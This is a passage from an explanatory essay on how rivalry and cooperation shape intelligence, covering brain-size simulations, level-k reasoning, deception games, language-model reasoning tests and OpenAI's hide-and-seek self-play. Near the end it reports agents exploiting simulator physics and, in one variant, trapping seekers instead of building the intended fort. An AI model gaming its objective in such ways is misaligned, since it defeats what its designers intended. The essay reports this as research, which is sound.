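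Counting neurons measures how complicated a player's behaviour could be, not how well it plays. A different kind of intelligence may affect cooperation differently. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that infers what others want and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. Cooperation emerged in their evolutionary simulations, but they had built the rule of cooperating with similar agents into the design. McNally's networks had to evolve their own rules and could also evolve ways to cheat.

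### Tricks, hunting skills and rival groups

Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, compared skills that help a group obtain food with skills that redistribute it, which may have different effects. In their model, the environment supplies up to 3,000 units of food a year. When food is short, groups receive it in proportion to their members' combined hunting skill, so groups with totals of 2,000 and 4,000 get 1,000 and 2,000 units. Members of a group share their food equally unless some know tricks for getting a larger share. These tricks don't change the group's total food.

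People occasionally invent tricks or hunting skills and learn others from members of their group. Genes determine the size of their memory, which starts at zero. A brain has 20 units plus one for each unit of memory, and parents must use two units of food to produce a child for each unit of its brain. So a child with no memory needs 40 units of food, and one with ten units of memory needs 60.

Markov and Markov first simulated a single group of 450 to 500 people who could learn tricks but not hunting skills. These people could already feed themselves, and nothing in their surroundings required larger brains, but larger brains evolved anyway. Someone who learns a good trick gets more food at the expense of others and can have more children. As tricks accumulate, people need a larger memory just to get an average share of the food. This is an almost pure Red Queen dynamic, because the tricks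 don't add any food to the total.

Growth stops because each extra unit of memory adds the same penalty but brings less benefit than the last. People in the model live for about 27 years on average, and a larger memory takes more of those years to fill before they can make full use of it.

After that, brains shrink somewhat. Small tricks spread faster than large ones regardless of their value, because some people always have enough free memory for a small trick but not a large one. Both take the same time to learn, so as small tricks take over, people can no longer fill a large memory before they die. Selection then favors smaller brains. Gavrilets and Vose also found that strategies became simpler as brains grew, although the harder ones were worth more.

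The race continues even as brains shrink. The surviving tricks become more effective for their size, so people keep getting better at taking food from one another. Markov and Markov compare this with human prehistory, in which culture developed faster after brains had stopped growing. The parallel is incomplete, because cultural development slows down in their model, where people can't improve or build on an existing skill.

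Markov and Markov then divided the population into competing groups of at most 40 or 15 people. Competition between groups had opposite effects on the two kinds of skill:

| What people can learn | One group, no competition | Many small groups, strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks only | Brains grow, then shrink somewhat | Brains grow less |
| Hunting skills only | Brains stay small | Brains grow more than tricks alone ever make them |
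| Both | Brains grow | Brains grow, and hunting skills crowd out tricks |

Tricks that members play on one another don't help their group against its rivals, and larger brains slow its reproduction. Competition therefore favours groups whose members keep their brains small by using smaller, more efficient tricks. Surprisingly, these members end up even better at tricking one another than people in the undivided population. Competition also makes hunting skills valuable, because groups with better hunters take food from the rest, whereas a single group already gets all the food there is.

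In the simulation, hunting is more productive than trickery only until the population reaches the limit of its food supply. After that, better hunting just moves food from one group to another. Members of a group are then cooperating to compete with other groups for a fixed amount of food, just as the tricksters compete for a fixed amount.

*Collective action and the collaborative brain* also finds that conflict between groups can favour cleverness. In that model the evolving trait is an ability to combine efforts, α. If each of n group members makes an effort x, the group achieves

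$$n^{\alpha}x.$$

At α = 1 this is simply the sum of their efforts, and above 1 the group achieves more than the sum. When groups work only against nature, members are tempted to leave the effort to others, and α rarely increases. When groups fight one another, their relative effort decides who wins, so every group has to make some effort. The ability then settles at about

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{s}-\frac{n-1}{\ln n},$$

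where s measures what it costs each individual. With eight members and s = 0.2, α is about 1.6, and together they achieve as much as 30 people working separately. With s = 0.4, the formula gives a negative number and the ability doesn't evolve beyond its starting level. Since every group improves, none ends up with a larger share. The ability can later help them hunt, however. In this account, people first learned to work together against other groups and then applied the skill to nature, whereas Alexander thought that hunting together came first.

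Markov and Markov found that brains could grow even more when accurate copying required extra brain capacity. They set this requirement as high as 30 units, which is more than the whole brain at the start. Most combinations of skills and group sizes still produced larger brains, often much larger than without the requirement. Accurate copying helps people learn large skills as well as small ones, so it weakens the trend towards simple skills. Markov and Markov think language may have had this effect. The requirement held back races driven by tricks alone, which never started under strong competition between groups and started in only about half the runs under moderate competition.

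Runaway growth in brain size can also happen without anyone trying to outdo anyone else. In the model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, knowledge helps people survive and lets their surroundings support more people, so a neighbour's discovery is mainly something to copy. Muthukrishna and colleagues attribute the runaway growth to knowledge that accumulates over generations, and explicitly not to a Machiavellian arms race. In their model, animals that learn alone can also evolve large brains, and Basava and colleagues set out to test this in octopuses and their relatives.

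Markov and Markov argue that Gavrilets and Vose's model is also about social learning, because brains in it grow when there is more to learn. But what males learn is valuable only while their rivals don't know it, so the model also describes an arms race. Either rivalry or useful knowledge can therefore drive a feedback loop between brains and culture, and we can't tell from the growth of brains which one is driving it.

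### Paying for a brain with energy

In all these models, the researchers chose the penalty for a larger brain, so the models can't predict how large a brain should get. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, based the main penalties on measurements, which let them predict brain and body size in kilograms. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, a later study of the same model, lists the energy needed to maintain a kilogram of brain as 313 megajoules a year, against 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue.

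The model includes only females. At each age, a female divides her spare energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, and evolution changes how she divides it. Her brain acquires skills, which she uses to get more energy. She faces four types of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner tried different mixtures of the four and compared the results with the brains and bodies of real hominins.

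The mix of challenges that best matched our own species was 60% alone against nature, 30% with a partner against nature, 10% between pairs and almost no competition between individuals. This mix produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average of about 1.3 for women. The share of challenges faced alone against nature also tended to rise from early to late species of *Homo*, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Alexander's theory.

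The formula for success explains why races go badly in the simulation. As in the contest for a prize of 100, a female's chance of success is her competence divided by the sum of her competence and the difficulty she faces, though young females also get help from their mothers. When she faces nature, the difficulty is fixed. If it is 1, a female who raises her competence from 1 to 3 raises her chance of success from 50% to 75%. When she faces a rival, the difficulty is the rival's competence. If both go from 1 to 3, each still succeeds half the time, but each now has a larger brain to feed and no extra energy to feed it.

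A female can gain by growing a somewhat larger brain than her rivals, so brain size may escalate for a while. Eventually, keeping up takes more energy than it brings in, and the best reply is to stop investing in growth and to reproduce early. In the contest for a prize of 100, the best reply to a rival who spent 100 was also to spend nothing. But if everyone gives up, a moderately large brain may be worth having again. González-Forero and Gardner found that in some cases brain size rose and fell indefinitely, while in others the swings grew until there was no brain growth at all. Such races occurred when groups competed moderately often and there was also a lot of cooperation.

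These swings occurred between rounds of a calculation and don't forecast how brain size would change over time. González-Forero and Gardner looked for a stable outcome by repeatedly calculating the best way to grow, given how everyone else grew in the previous round. In the cases with swings, the calculation reached no stable brain size, and they discarded those cases.

Competition between individuals could enlarge brains in the model. If learning continued to bring benefits well into youth, more competition produced brains larger than ours, but on smaller bodies. The best match to human proportions therefore excludes competition between individuals.

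Cooperation makes brains smaller because a partner's skill can substitute for one's own. In the version of the model that fits humans best, the skill of a pair is the geometric mean of the partners' skills (the square root of their product). A female who increases her own skill by 21% increases the pair's by only 10%, but she must supply all the extra energy her larger brain needs. González-Forero and Gardner point to naked mole rats, which cooperate more in raising young than other mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size.

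Competition between pairs, in which individuals also rely on a partner, generally made brains smaller. It shrank bodies even more, so brains became larger relative to bodies. Markov and Markov cite González-Forero and Gardner as agreeing with them that competition between groups can enlarge brains, but in most versions of the model it enlarged them only relative to bodies.

The 60% figure comes from fitting a model to adult brain weight and body weight, not from measuring how our ancestors spent their days. To match those two numbers, González-Forero and Gardner could vary three proportions, two patterns of returns from learning and three ways of combining partners' skills. They also kept several less certain settings that reproduce human growth well when every challenge is faced alone against nature. With those settings, such challenges are enough to produce a brain of Neanderthal size,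 and adding social challenges reduces it to the size of ours. The best human mixture also gave roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood, but no mixture closely matched *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo naledi* or *Australopithecus afarensis*.

### Brain growth as a by-product

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), by González-Forero, revised the explanation for brain growth in this model. The earlier study calculated only the endpoint of evolution, whereas this one traced the path there and separated direct selection on a trait from changes that occur because the trait is genetically correlated with another. Under the conditions that fit our species, adult brain mass increased from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms without direct selection for larger brains.

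In the model, direct selection acted only on the number of ovarian follicles nearly ready to release an egg, which determines fertility. Genes that produced a larger brain also produced more of these follicles later in life. This fits the idea that a skilled adult recovers the energy she invested in her brain as a child. Without this genetic correlation, brain size would not have evolved. Hard ecological challenges, and possibly accumulated culture, matter because they create the correlation. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) therefore describes the human brain as a possible by-product of selection for fertility.

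That description depends partly on how the model defines success. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility proportional to the number of follicles, so direct selection could act only on follicle number. If indirect effects count too, selection favoured larger brains at every age to begin with, so one could equally say that brains grew because they helped females feed themselves and reproduce. The more informative result is that brains can double in size without any new reward for intelligence if the way energy and skills build up over a lifetime changes.

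The outcome also depends on the ancestors. With the mixture of challenges that fits humans, large-bodied ancestors similar to australopithecines evolve human-sized brains, but another starting population loses its brain altogether. When individuals face every challenge alone against nature, that same population evolves a large brain, so in this model social challenges make brain growth more precarious.

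### Why the models disagree

Gavrilets and Vose found that rivalry between individuals can drive brain growth, while González-Forero and Gardner found almost no role for it. But individuals in the two models compete for different things. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, males compete for mates, and females give birth at a constant rate however hard the males compete. Apart from causing additional deaths among children, the race only changes who the fathers are. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females compete for the energy that their brains run on, so a race can leave everyone without enough energy to support a brain. That model has no males, so it is weak evidence against sexual rivalry as a cause of human intelligence.

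The models also differ in whether groups can die out. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, losing groups may die out and the winners' descendants replace them, which counteracts the temptation to leave the effort to others. Markov and Markov's groups can also grow, split or disappear. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, partners face a challenge together but don't belong to a lasting group that can go extinct. A female who relies on her partner's skill saves energy, and no group later suffers for it. This difference probably explains much of why cooperation favours bigger brains in some models and smaller ones in González-Forero and Gardner's.

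Whether the race appears to have ended also depends on how intelligence is defined. González-Forero and Gardner use a single general skill for finding food and beating rivals. An adult's skill is proportional to the weight of her brain, so skill stops growing if brains do. In Markov and Markov's model, people become better tricksters while their brains shrink, so someone measuring only brain size would wrongly conclude that the race had ended. McNally and colleagues count neurons, so they would miss any improvement in how a player uses its neurons.

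*The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (2025) describes a continuum between conflict and cooperation. An individual can benefit from misleading others and making them less certain when their interests conflict, but benefits from being easy to understand when they share a goal. McNally's networks evolved a simple form of deception because a player's moves could mislead an opponent about what it would do next. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females can't mislead anyone because only their level of skill matters. The model therefore tests only part of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, namely whether rivalry in general skill could produce human brains.

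González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose settling such disputes by testing the predictions of several models against the same data. They would use both changes in brain and body size over hominin evolution and the growth of individuals from birth to adulthood, because two models may predict the same evolutionary changes but different patterns of growth. Models of tricks and games can't yet be tested this way, since they don't predict brain weights or how children grow.

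## Outguessing others and why deeper reasoning stops paying

The simulations measured cleverness by memory, neurons or brain weight. Game theorists measure depth of reasoning, the number of steps in "I think that you think that I think", which applies more directly to rivals. Their standard test is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins.

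A player who doesn't think about the others might pick anything, which comes to 50 on average. Someone who expects this picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Someone who expects the others to pick 33.3 picks 22.2, and one more step leads to 14.8. This is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, and a player at any higher level k gives the best reply to players at level k − 1. The general formula, which appears in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026), is

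$$\text{guess at level } k = 50\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k.$$

The guesses approach 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium. But picking 0 is a poor way to win. If everyone else in a large group is a level-1 player and picks 33.3, the target is 22.2, and a level-2 player hits it. A player who picks 0 misses by 22.2, twice as much as the level-1 players.

Real groups are more mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses clustered near 37 in the original experiment, which the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995. If the average is 37, the target is 24.7. A level-2 guess misses by 2.4, level 1 by 8.7 and level 3 by 9.9. A guess of 0 misses by 24.7, almost as much as the 25.3 for someone who picks 50 without thinking.

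This depends on the size of the group. With only two players, the lower guess always wins, because two-thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the guesses. A player who picks 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the other player guesses.

Level-k players assume everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, they expect a mix of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and picks two-thirds of that, 27.8. Mohlin reports in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (2009) that experiments usually find most people reason at level 1 or 2, and that level 3 or higher is very rare.

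### When best replies go in circles

In matching pennies, a hider chooses heads or tails and a seeker guesses which. The seeker wins 1 from the hider if the guess is right and loses 1 to the hider if it is wrong. Extra steps of reasoning soon lead back to an earlier choice, whereas in the guessing game each step leads to a new number.

Suppose a level-0 hider tends to choose heads. A level-1 seeker guesses heads, a level-2 hider expects this and chooses tails, a level-3 seeker guesses tails, and a level-4 hider goes back to heads. After all that reasoning, the level-4 hider makes the same choice as the level-0 hider and loses to a level-1 seeker. Choosing at random avoids this, as it did for the fugitive at the bridges, but a player who does so can't take advantage of a predictable opponent.

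Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that when a game has a limited number of moves, a sequence of best replies must eventually settle on one move or start to repeat. In their example, two people each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pool. If a level-0 player claims six books out of ten, the best reply is to claim four, and the best reply to that is to claim six. A level-2 player therefore makes the same claim as a level-0 player. In games like these, a player benefits from knowing where the opponent will stop, and the ability to think further helps only when combined with that knowledge.

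### Does evolution favour deeper reasoners?

In a 1993 model by the economist Dale Stahl, some players are born with a fixed move, while others can work out what less sophisticated players will do and know exactly how common each type is. Even with this advantage, the deeper reasoners did not outcompete the rest. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) summarise his conclusion in *Evolution of a theory of mind* by saying that being right is as good as being smart. A player born with the right move does as well as one who deduces it, and does better if thinking uses any energy.

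But Stahl's players face the same game over and over, so a fixed move can keep working. Mohlin asked what happens when people face unfamiliar games. In his model, individuals inherit a level of reasoning instead of a move. They meet in random pairs, and levels that earn more than average become more common. Deeper reasoning carries no penalty of its own, so only the games themselves can limit it.

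The result depends on the game. When both players want to make the same choice, everyone above level 0 chooses the same thing, so reasoning further is useless. In games like the snowdrift game, players of different levels coexist. With the payoffs used earlier, a level-1 player expects a partner who shovels half the time. On average, shovelling then earns 27.5 and sitting in the car earns 25, so level-1 players shovel. Level-2 players expect their partner to shovel, so they sit. Neither level can take over, just as neither shovellers nor idlers could. In one stable mixture, four in seven players are at level 1 and three in seven are at level 2.

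Players who don't reason at all can even be the majority. Mohlin constructs a three-move game in which everyone who reasons chooses the same move. That move does very well against players who choose at random, but two reasoners earn nothing from each other, while a random player earns 5/3 on average against a reasoner. The population can settle with 15 in 19 players choosing at random.

Deeper reasoners win outright in what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, where the best reply is always to be somewhat more cunning than the opponent. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two people each name an amount from 0 to 200. If the amounts differ, both receive the lower one, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. A level-1 player names 196, and deeper players undercut one another. If nobody can tell how deeply anyone else reasons, the deepest reasoners take over. The winners of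 this arms race end up worse off, because the undercutting can continue until everyone names 0 and gets nothing.

The outcome changes if deeper reasoners can recognise shallower ones. A level-2 player who recognises a level-1 player names 195 and gets 197, while the level-1 player gets 193. Two level-2 players also recognise each other, and Mohlin assumes that they then follow the reasoning all the way down to 0. A shallow newcomer among deep reasoners therefore earns far more than they earn from each other, and every level above 0 can survive. The assumption that equally deep reasoners always go down to 0 is strong, but Mohlin found similar results with two alternative assumptions.

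### Learning whom you are playing

Mohlin's players meet once, whereas Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players who meet repeatedly and learn from each other's moves. A level-0 player only tracks how often the opponent makes each choice. A level-1 player works out how a level-0 player is learning. Players at level 2 and above must also work out which of the lower levels they are facing. Devaine and colleagues had players at levels 0 to 4 play one another for 512 rounds at a time, then used the average winnings to calculate which levels would spread.

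In matching pennies, deeper players beat shallower ones because they learned where in the circle of best replies their opponent would stop. But they won by less as the gap in depth grew, because a very deep reasoner has more kinds of opponent to tell apart and so predicts each of them less accurately. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost, and it did not stop the race toward deeper reasoning. When all interactions were competitive, level 0 died out first, then level 1 and so on, until only level 4 was left, the deepest that the simulation allowed.

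Depth stopped increasing when players needed to coordinate. Devaine and colleagues used the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players prefer different options but both do badly unless they choose the same one. Two level-0 players or two level-1 players failed to coordinate, but a level-1 player did very well with a deeper partner, who could predict its choice and go along with it. Reasoning beyond level 2 brought no benefit, and the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. The same mixture usually emerged when players faced both games, as long as a large enough share of their interactions were cooperative. That share could be smaller when each interaction lasted longer.

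This is a narrow kind of cooperation, because neither player can gain by betraying the other. Devaine and colleagues note that in the prisoner's dilemma their players defect at every level of reasoning. Shallow reasoning can therefore be enough for people who want to coordinate, but it doesn't give them a reason to cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

People don't always reason as deeply as they can, either. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (2014), the same researchers had 26 people play matching pennies against artificial players of this kind. In some sessions, the participants thought they were playing against other people in the room, and in others that they were choosing between slot machines. They beat the more sophisticated artificial players when they believed they were playing people, and lost to them when they believed they were gambling. They received the same feedback in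 both cases, so the difference probably came from whether they tried to reason about an opponent's thinking.

### Reasoning your way to a smaller prize

Lenaerts and colleagues studied the centipede game, in which thinking ahead can leave both players worse off. Two players take turns to either take 80% of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player, or pass, which doubles the pot. The pot starts at 0.50, so taking it immediately earns 0.40 and leaves 0.10. If the players pass at all four turns, one gets 6.40 and the other 1.60.

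The player with the last turn can get 3.20 by taking the pot and only 1.60 by passing. The player before that should expect this and take 1.60 rather than pass and get 0.80. The same argument applies at every earlier turn, so two perfectly rational players stop at once. Real people usually stop between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

In the simulation, each individual inherited a belief about when others would take the pot and a depth of reasoning from 0 to 4. Each step of reasoning could lead an individual to plan to take the pot earlier, but individuals sometimes made mistakes. Although deeper reasoning carried no penalty, a depth of 2 became the most common and a depth of 4 was among the rarest. Successful individuals tended to start with an overly optimistic belief about others, reason two or three steps, and take the pot about halfway through the game. They did better than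 perfectly rational players would have done against each other.

The result depended on individuals making mistakes. When they went wrong in no more than about 6% of their reasoning steps, only stopping at once was stable, of the two outcomes that Lenaerts and colleagues compared. Above about 12%, selection favoured the optimists. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate, 19%, and the strength of selection to best match how people had played in experiments, so that match is not independent evidence for the model. The preference for level 2 also depends on how individuals reason, since two other reasoning procedures favoured levels 0 and 1. When the pot stayed the same size, individuals who reasoned little or not at all and took the pot early did best. The simulation supports the idea that selection can limit the depth of reasoning even when thinking carries no penalty, but it is weak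 evidence for any particular limit.

### The case for understanding others

Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, argue that understanding other people brings a clear advantage when new situations keep appearing. In their basic model, one player moves, then a second player chooses between two outcomes, so the first player needs to predict that choice. A naive player treats every game as a separate problem and has to see it before knowing what to do. A player with a theory of mind knows that the other has preferences, learns what they are, and applies this knowledge to games that neither has seen before.

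The advantage comes from the number of things each type has to learn. Each game has four possible endings, so n outcomes can form n⁴ games but only about n²/2 pairs. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs and 100 million possible games. If players have had a million rounds by the time there are 100 outcomes, they can have seen nearly all of the pairs but no more than 1% of the games.

Monte and colleagues prove that, in the long run, players with a theory of mind learn almost everything and naive players learn almost nothing if the number of rounds grows faster than n² but slower than n⁴. If new outcomes arrive too fast for this range, both kinds of player are overwhelmed, and if they arrive too slowly for it, both learn almost everything.

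The result counters one of Stahl's points, because a fixed move can't stay right when the game keeps changing. But it doesn't show that evolution favours ever-deeper reasoning. In the basic model, the first player needs to know only what the second player wants, which takes one step of reasoning. Longer games do require players to know what others know about each other, but they gain this knowledge without extra effort because everyone sees the same choices. The theorem compares having a theory of mind with having none, whereas both Mohlin and Devaine et al. compare different depths of reasoning. Both conclusions can hold if selection strongly favours the first step or two and only weakly favours further steps.

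Monte and colleagues also leave out deception. Their players respond to how a large population behaves, so no individual can gain by hiding what it wants, though doing so can be very profitable in a deal between two people.

### Deception and scepticism

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated such a deal. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, guesses which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second round. The buyer's preferences for the two fruits always add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

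A naive buyer considers only how tasty and how far away each fruit is. If this buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least about 8 to the buyer and charge slightly less than 8. A buyer who reasons one step further anticipates this and eats a very close apple even when the orange would be nicer, so that the seller thinks oranges are unpopular and sets a low price for them.

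A seller who reasons one step deeper than this buyer stops believing such choices. Everyone takes the apple when it is close, so the seller ignores that choice as uninformative. Alon and colleagues found that a buyer one step deeper still behaves much like the earlier deceiver but can mislead the seller only slightly, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. The seller's scepticism therefore nearly ends the race in deception after a few steps, although the buyer still hides a good deal about which fruit it prefers.

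Each further level of reasoning also multiplies the computation required. If there are M possible types of opponent, a player at level k has to solve about Mᵏ planning problems. With ten types, that is 10 problems at level 1, 1,000 at level 3 and 100,000 at level 5. Deeper reasoning can also do harm. A sceptical seller who meets a naive buyer ignores honest information, and in related work Alon and colleagues found that misplaced suspicion made agents stop trusting each other and lose rewards. However, the simulation makes misplaced suspicion more likely, because each agent assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it and never checks this assumption.

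In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) ask whether honest cooperation can survive when deception is possible, using a model in which people's preferences evolve together with their ability to deceive. Sophistication itself lowers fitness, but a more sophisticated individual sees what a less sophisticated one wants and can make them believe anything about what it will do. Equally sophisticated individuals can see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin prove that in most games behaviour can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that it gives both players the highest payoff they can get by acting alike. If equals did worse than this with each other, newcomers could spread by cooperating efficiently among themselves while behaving like everyone else towards others.

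This doesn't guarantee that cooperation is stable, since there may be no stable state. When deception always works on less sophisticated people, efficient behaviour survives only if nobody could gain by departing from it, which rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the published version (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), deception works only some of the time, and efficient behaviour is stable if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

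The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows roughly how this works. Defecting against a cooperator earns 75 instead of 50, a gain of 25. Suppose deception works half the time, and a would-be deceiver cooperates the rest of the time to avoid retaliation. The average gain is then 12.5 per meeting. If the sophistication needed to deceive lowers deceivers' payoff by 10 per meeting, they still come out ahead and spread. If it lowers their payoff by 15, they do worse than honest cooperators. Making deception harder to learn or easier to detect can therefore protect cooperation.

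Deceivers with different levels of sophistication can also coexist. In the 2015 version, Heller and Mohlin show this for rock-paper-scissors, where more sophisticated players beat less sophisticated ones, but the effort of being sophisticated offsets their gains. The conclusion about efficiency also depends on equally sophisticated players being able to read each other. If they can't, a population can remain stuck with inefficient behaviour.

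### How deeply language models reason

Language models can carry out many steps of reasoning without a larger brain, so they are a useful test of whether computation is the main limit. Two early models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50, the level-0 guess, in a three-player version of the guessing game, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). Newer models reason more steps ahead than most people. Teo cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18, between levels 2 and 3. That is too low against a group of people averaging 37, and a guess of 22 would beat it.

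Teo's own experiments, from June 2026, used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo concludes that a model's size sets its depth of reasoning, and that the models retrieve a familiar answer for a type of game instead of working one out. In a repeated game about contributing to a shared pot, the models, unlike people, didn't revise their behaviour when they saw what others contributed.

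Familiar games are a problem for these tests because a model may reproduce the answer from its training data. In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on one new game and three altered ones. Each level of reasoning up to 9, and in most games up to 10, corresponds to a different move. In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, and a player who requests exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24. A level-0 player asks for 70, level 1 asks for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

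When Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply their opponent reasoned, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek made exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, mainly because it stopped one step short when the required depth was greater than 4, though it calculated each best reply correctly. Every model came within one level of the right move more than 80% of the time in every game. The models reasoned much more deeply than people usually do, and since the test stopped at level 10, it doesn't show where their limit is.

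Working out the opponent's level was harder. Zhang and Sarkar gave the models 30 of the opponent's past moves instead of a description. When these moves contained little randomness, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the request game but only 10% to 18% in an auction, where most wrong answers were off by one level. In a bargaining game, it was below 3%. The models did better when they explicitly considered what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet was right 40% of the time when it did this and 19% when it didn't. However, it did this in only 6% of trials, and those trials may have been easier.

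The models also reasoned too far. When the past moves came from a level-0 opponent, a single best reply would have been correct. The models often identified this opponent's behaviour accurately, but then reasoned several steps further and chose a move suited to an opponent that reasons much more deeply.

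## Machines that train by competing with each other

A player can also learn to beat rivals without working out what they think, by playing many games and repeating whatever won. Computer programs do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In self-play, the program's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Programs that learned largely this way have beaten leading human players at Go and at computer games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

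An arms race is useful to the people who build these programs. In the contest for a prize of 100, the resources that rivals spent on cleverness were wasted, but these developers want the cleverness itself. They benefit only if the race keeps going, and the skills it produces may be useless except for beating the same rivals.

### Why a rival keeps teaching

A program that is learning to escape from a maze fails often at first, and the difference between its failures and its successes tells it which turns to avoid. Once it escapes every time, every attempt earns the same reward and it has nothing left to learn. A maze so hard that the program never escapes is just as useless. If the program succeeds with probability p, and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the variance of its reward is

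$$p(1-p).$$

If a program's reward is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and it succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. At a success rate of 99%, it is about 0.01, or 4% of the peak. Variance is only a rough guide to how much a program can learn, but if the reward is always the same, it doesn't show which actions are good and which are bad.

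Self-play tends to keep a program's chance of winning near one half. Suppose a program finds a trick that beats its opponent nine times in ten. Soon it is playing a copy that knows the same trick, so it wins about half its games again and has to find a way to beat its own trick. Researchers call this sequence of new tasks an autocurriculum, because the learning agents create it for one another. Nobody has to design the tasks or decide when the program is ready for a harder one.

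### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, is the best-known demonstration. Teams of one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point at each moment when all of them were hidden and lost a point when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

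At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter.

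Baker and colleagues expected the race to end at this point, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This works because agents in the simulation can move themselves even when they are off the ground, and a box they are gripping moves with them. The hiders responded by learning to lock all the boxes before they built anything.

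Each team's solution became the other team's next problem, but the scores didn't reliably show this progress. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against box riding, because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box. When one side's gain is the other's loss, scores can stay steady whether both sides are improving or neither is.

The race also depended on the environment, since a rival can keep an agent looking for new tricks only if there are more to find. In a world without interior walls, one hider and one seeker got through only two stages, and the hider ended up carrying a box as a shield. Baker and colleagues think that even the full version probably has no seventh stage.

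In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and boxed them in.

### Did the skills carry over?

Baker and colleagues tested whether learning to build shelters and move ramps in hide-and-seek helps agents learn other tasks with boxes more quickly. On five new tasks, they compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents whose earlier training had rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations.

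| New task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
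| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

The last result is surprising, because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be used outside it. Where earlier training did help, it may have improved how agents represented what they saw, rather than taught them a skill such as stacking boxes against a wall.

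Agents from later stages of the race were not consistently better at the new tasks either. At locking a box and returning, scores rose with every stage, and sixth-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. But first-stage agents were excellent at counting hidden boxes, and later ones lost this ability. On the two building tasks, first-stage agents did about as well as the rest, though they had never used a tool. The race did produce some broadly useful abilities, mainly in memory and navigation, but much less than you might expect from the increasingly elaborate strategies. The agents were also small networks that began with no knowledge of the world, so we can't tell from this result what a more capable learner would carry over.

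### Winning every round without getting better

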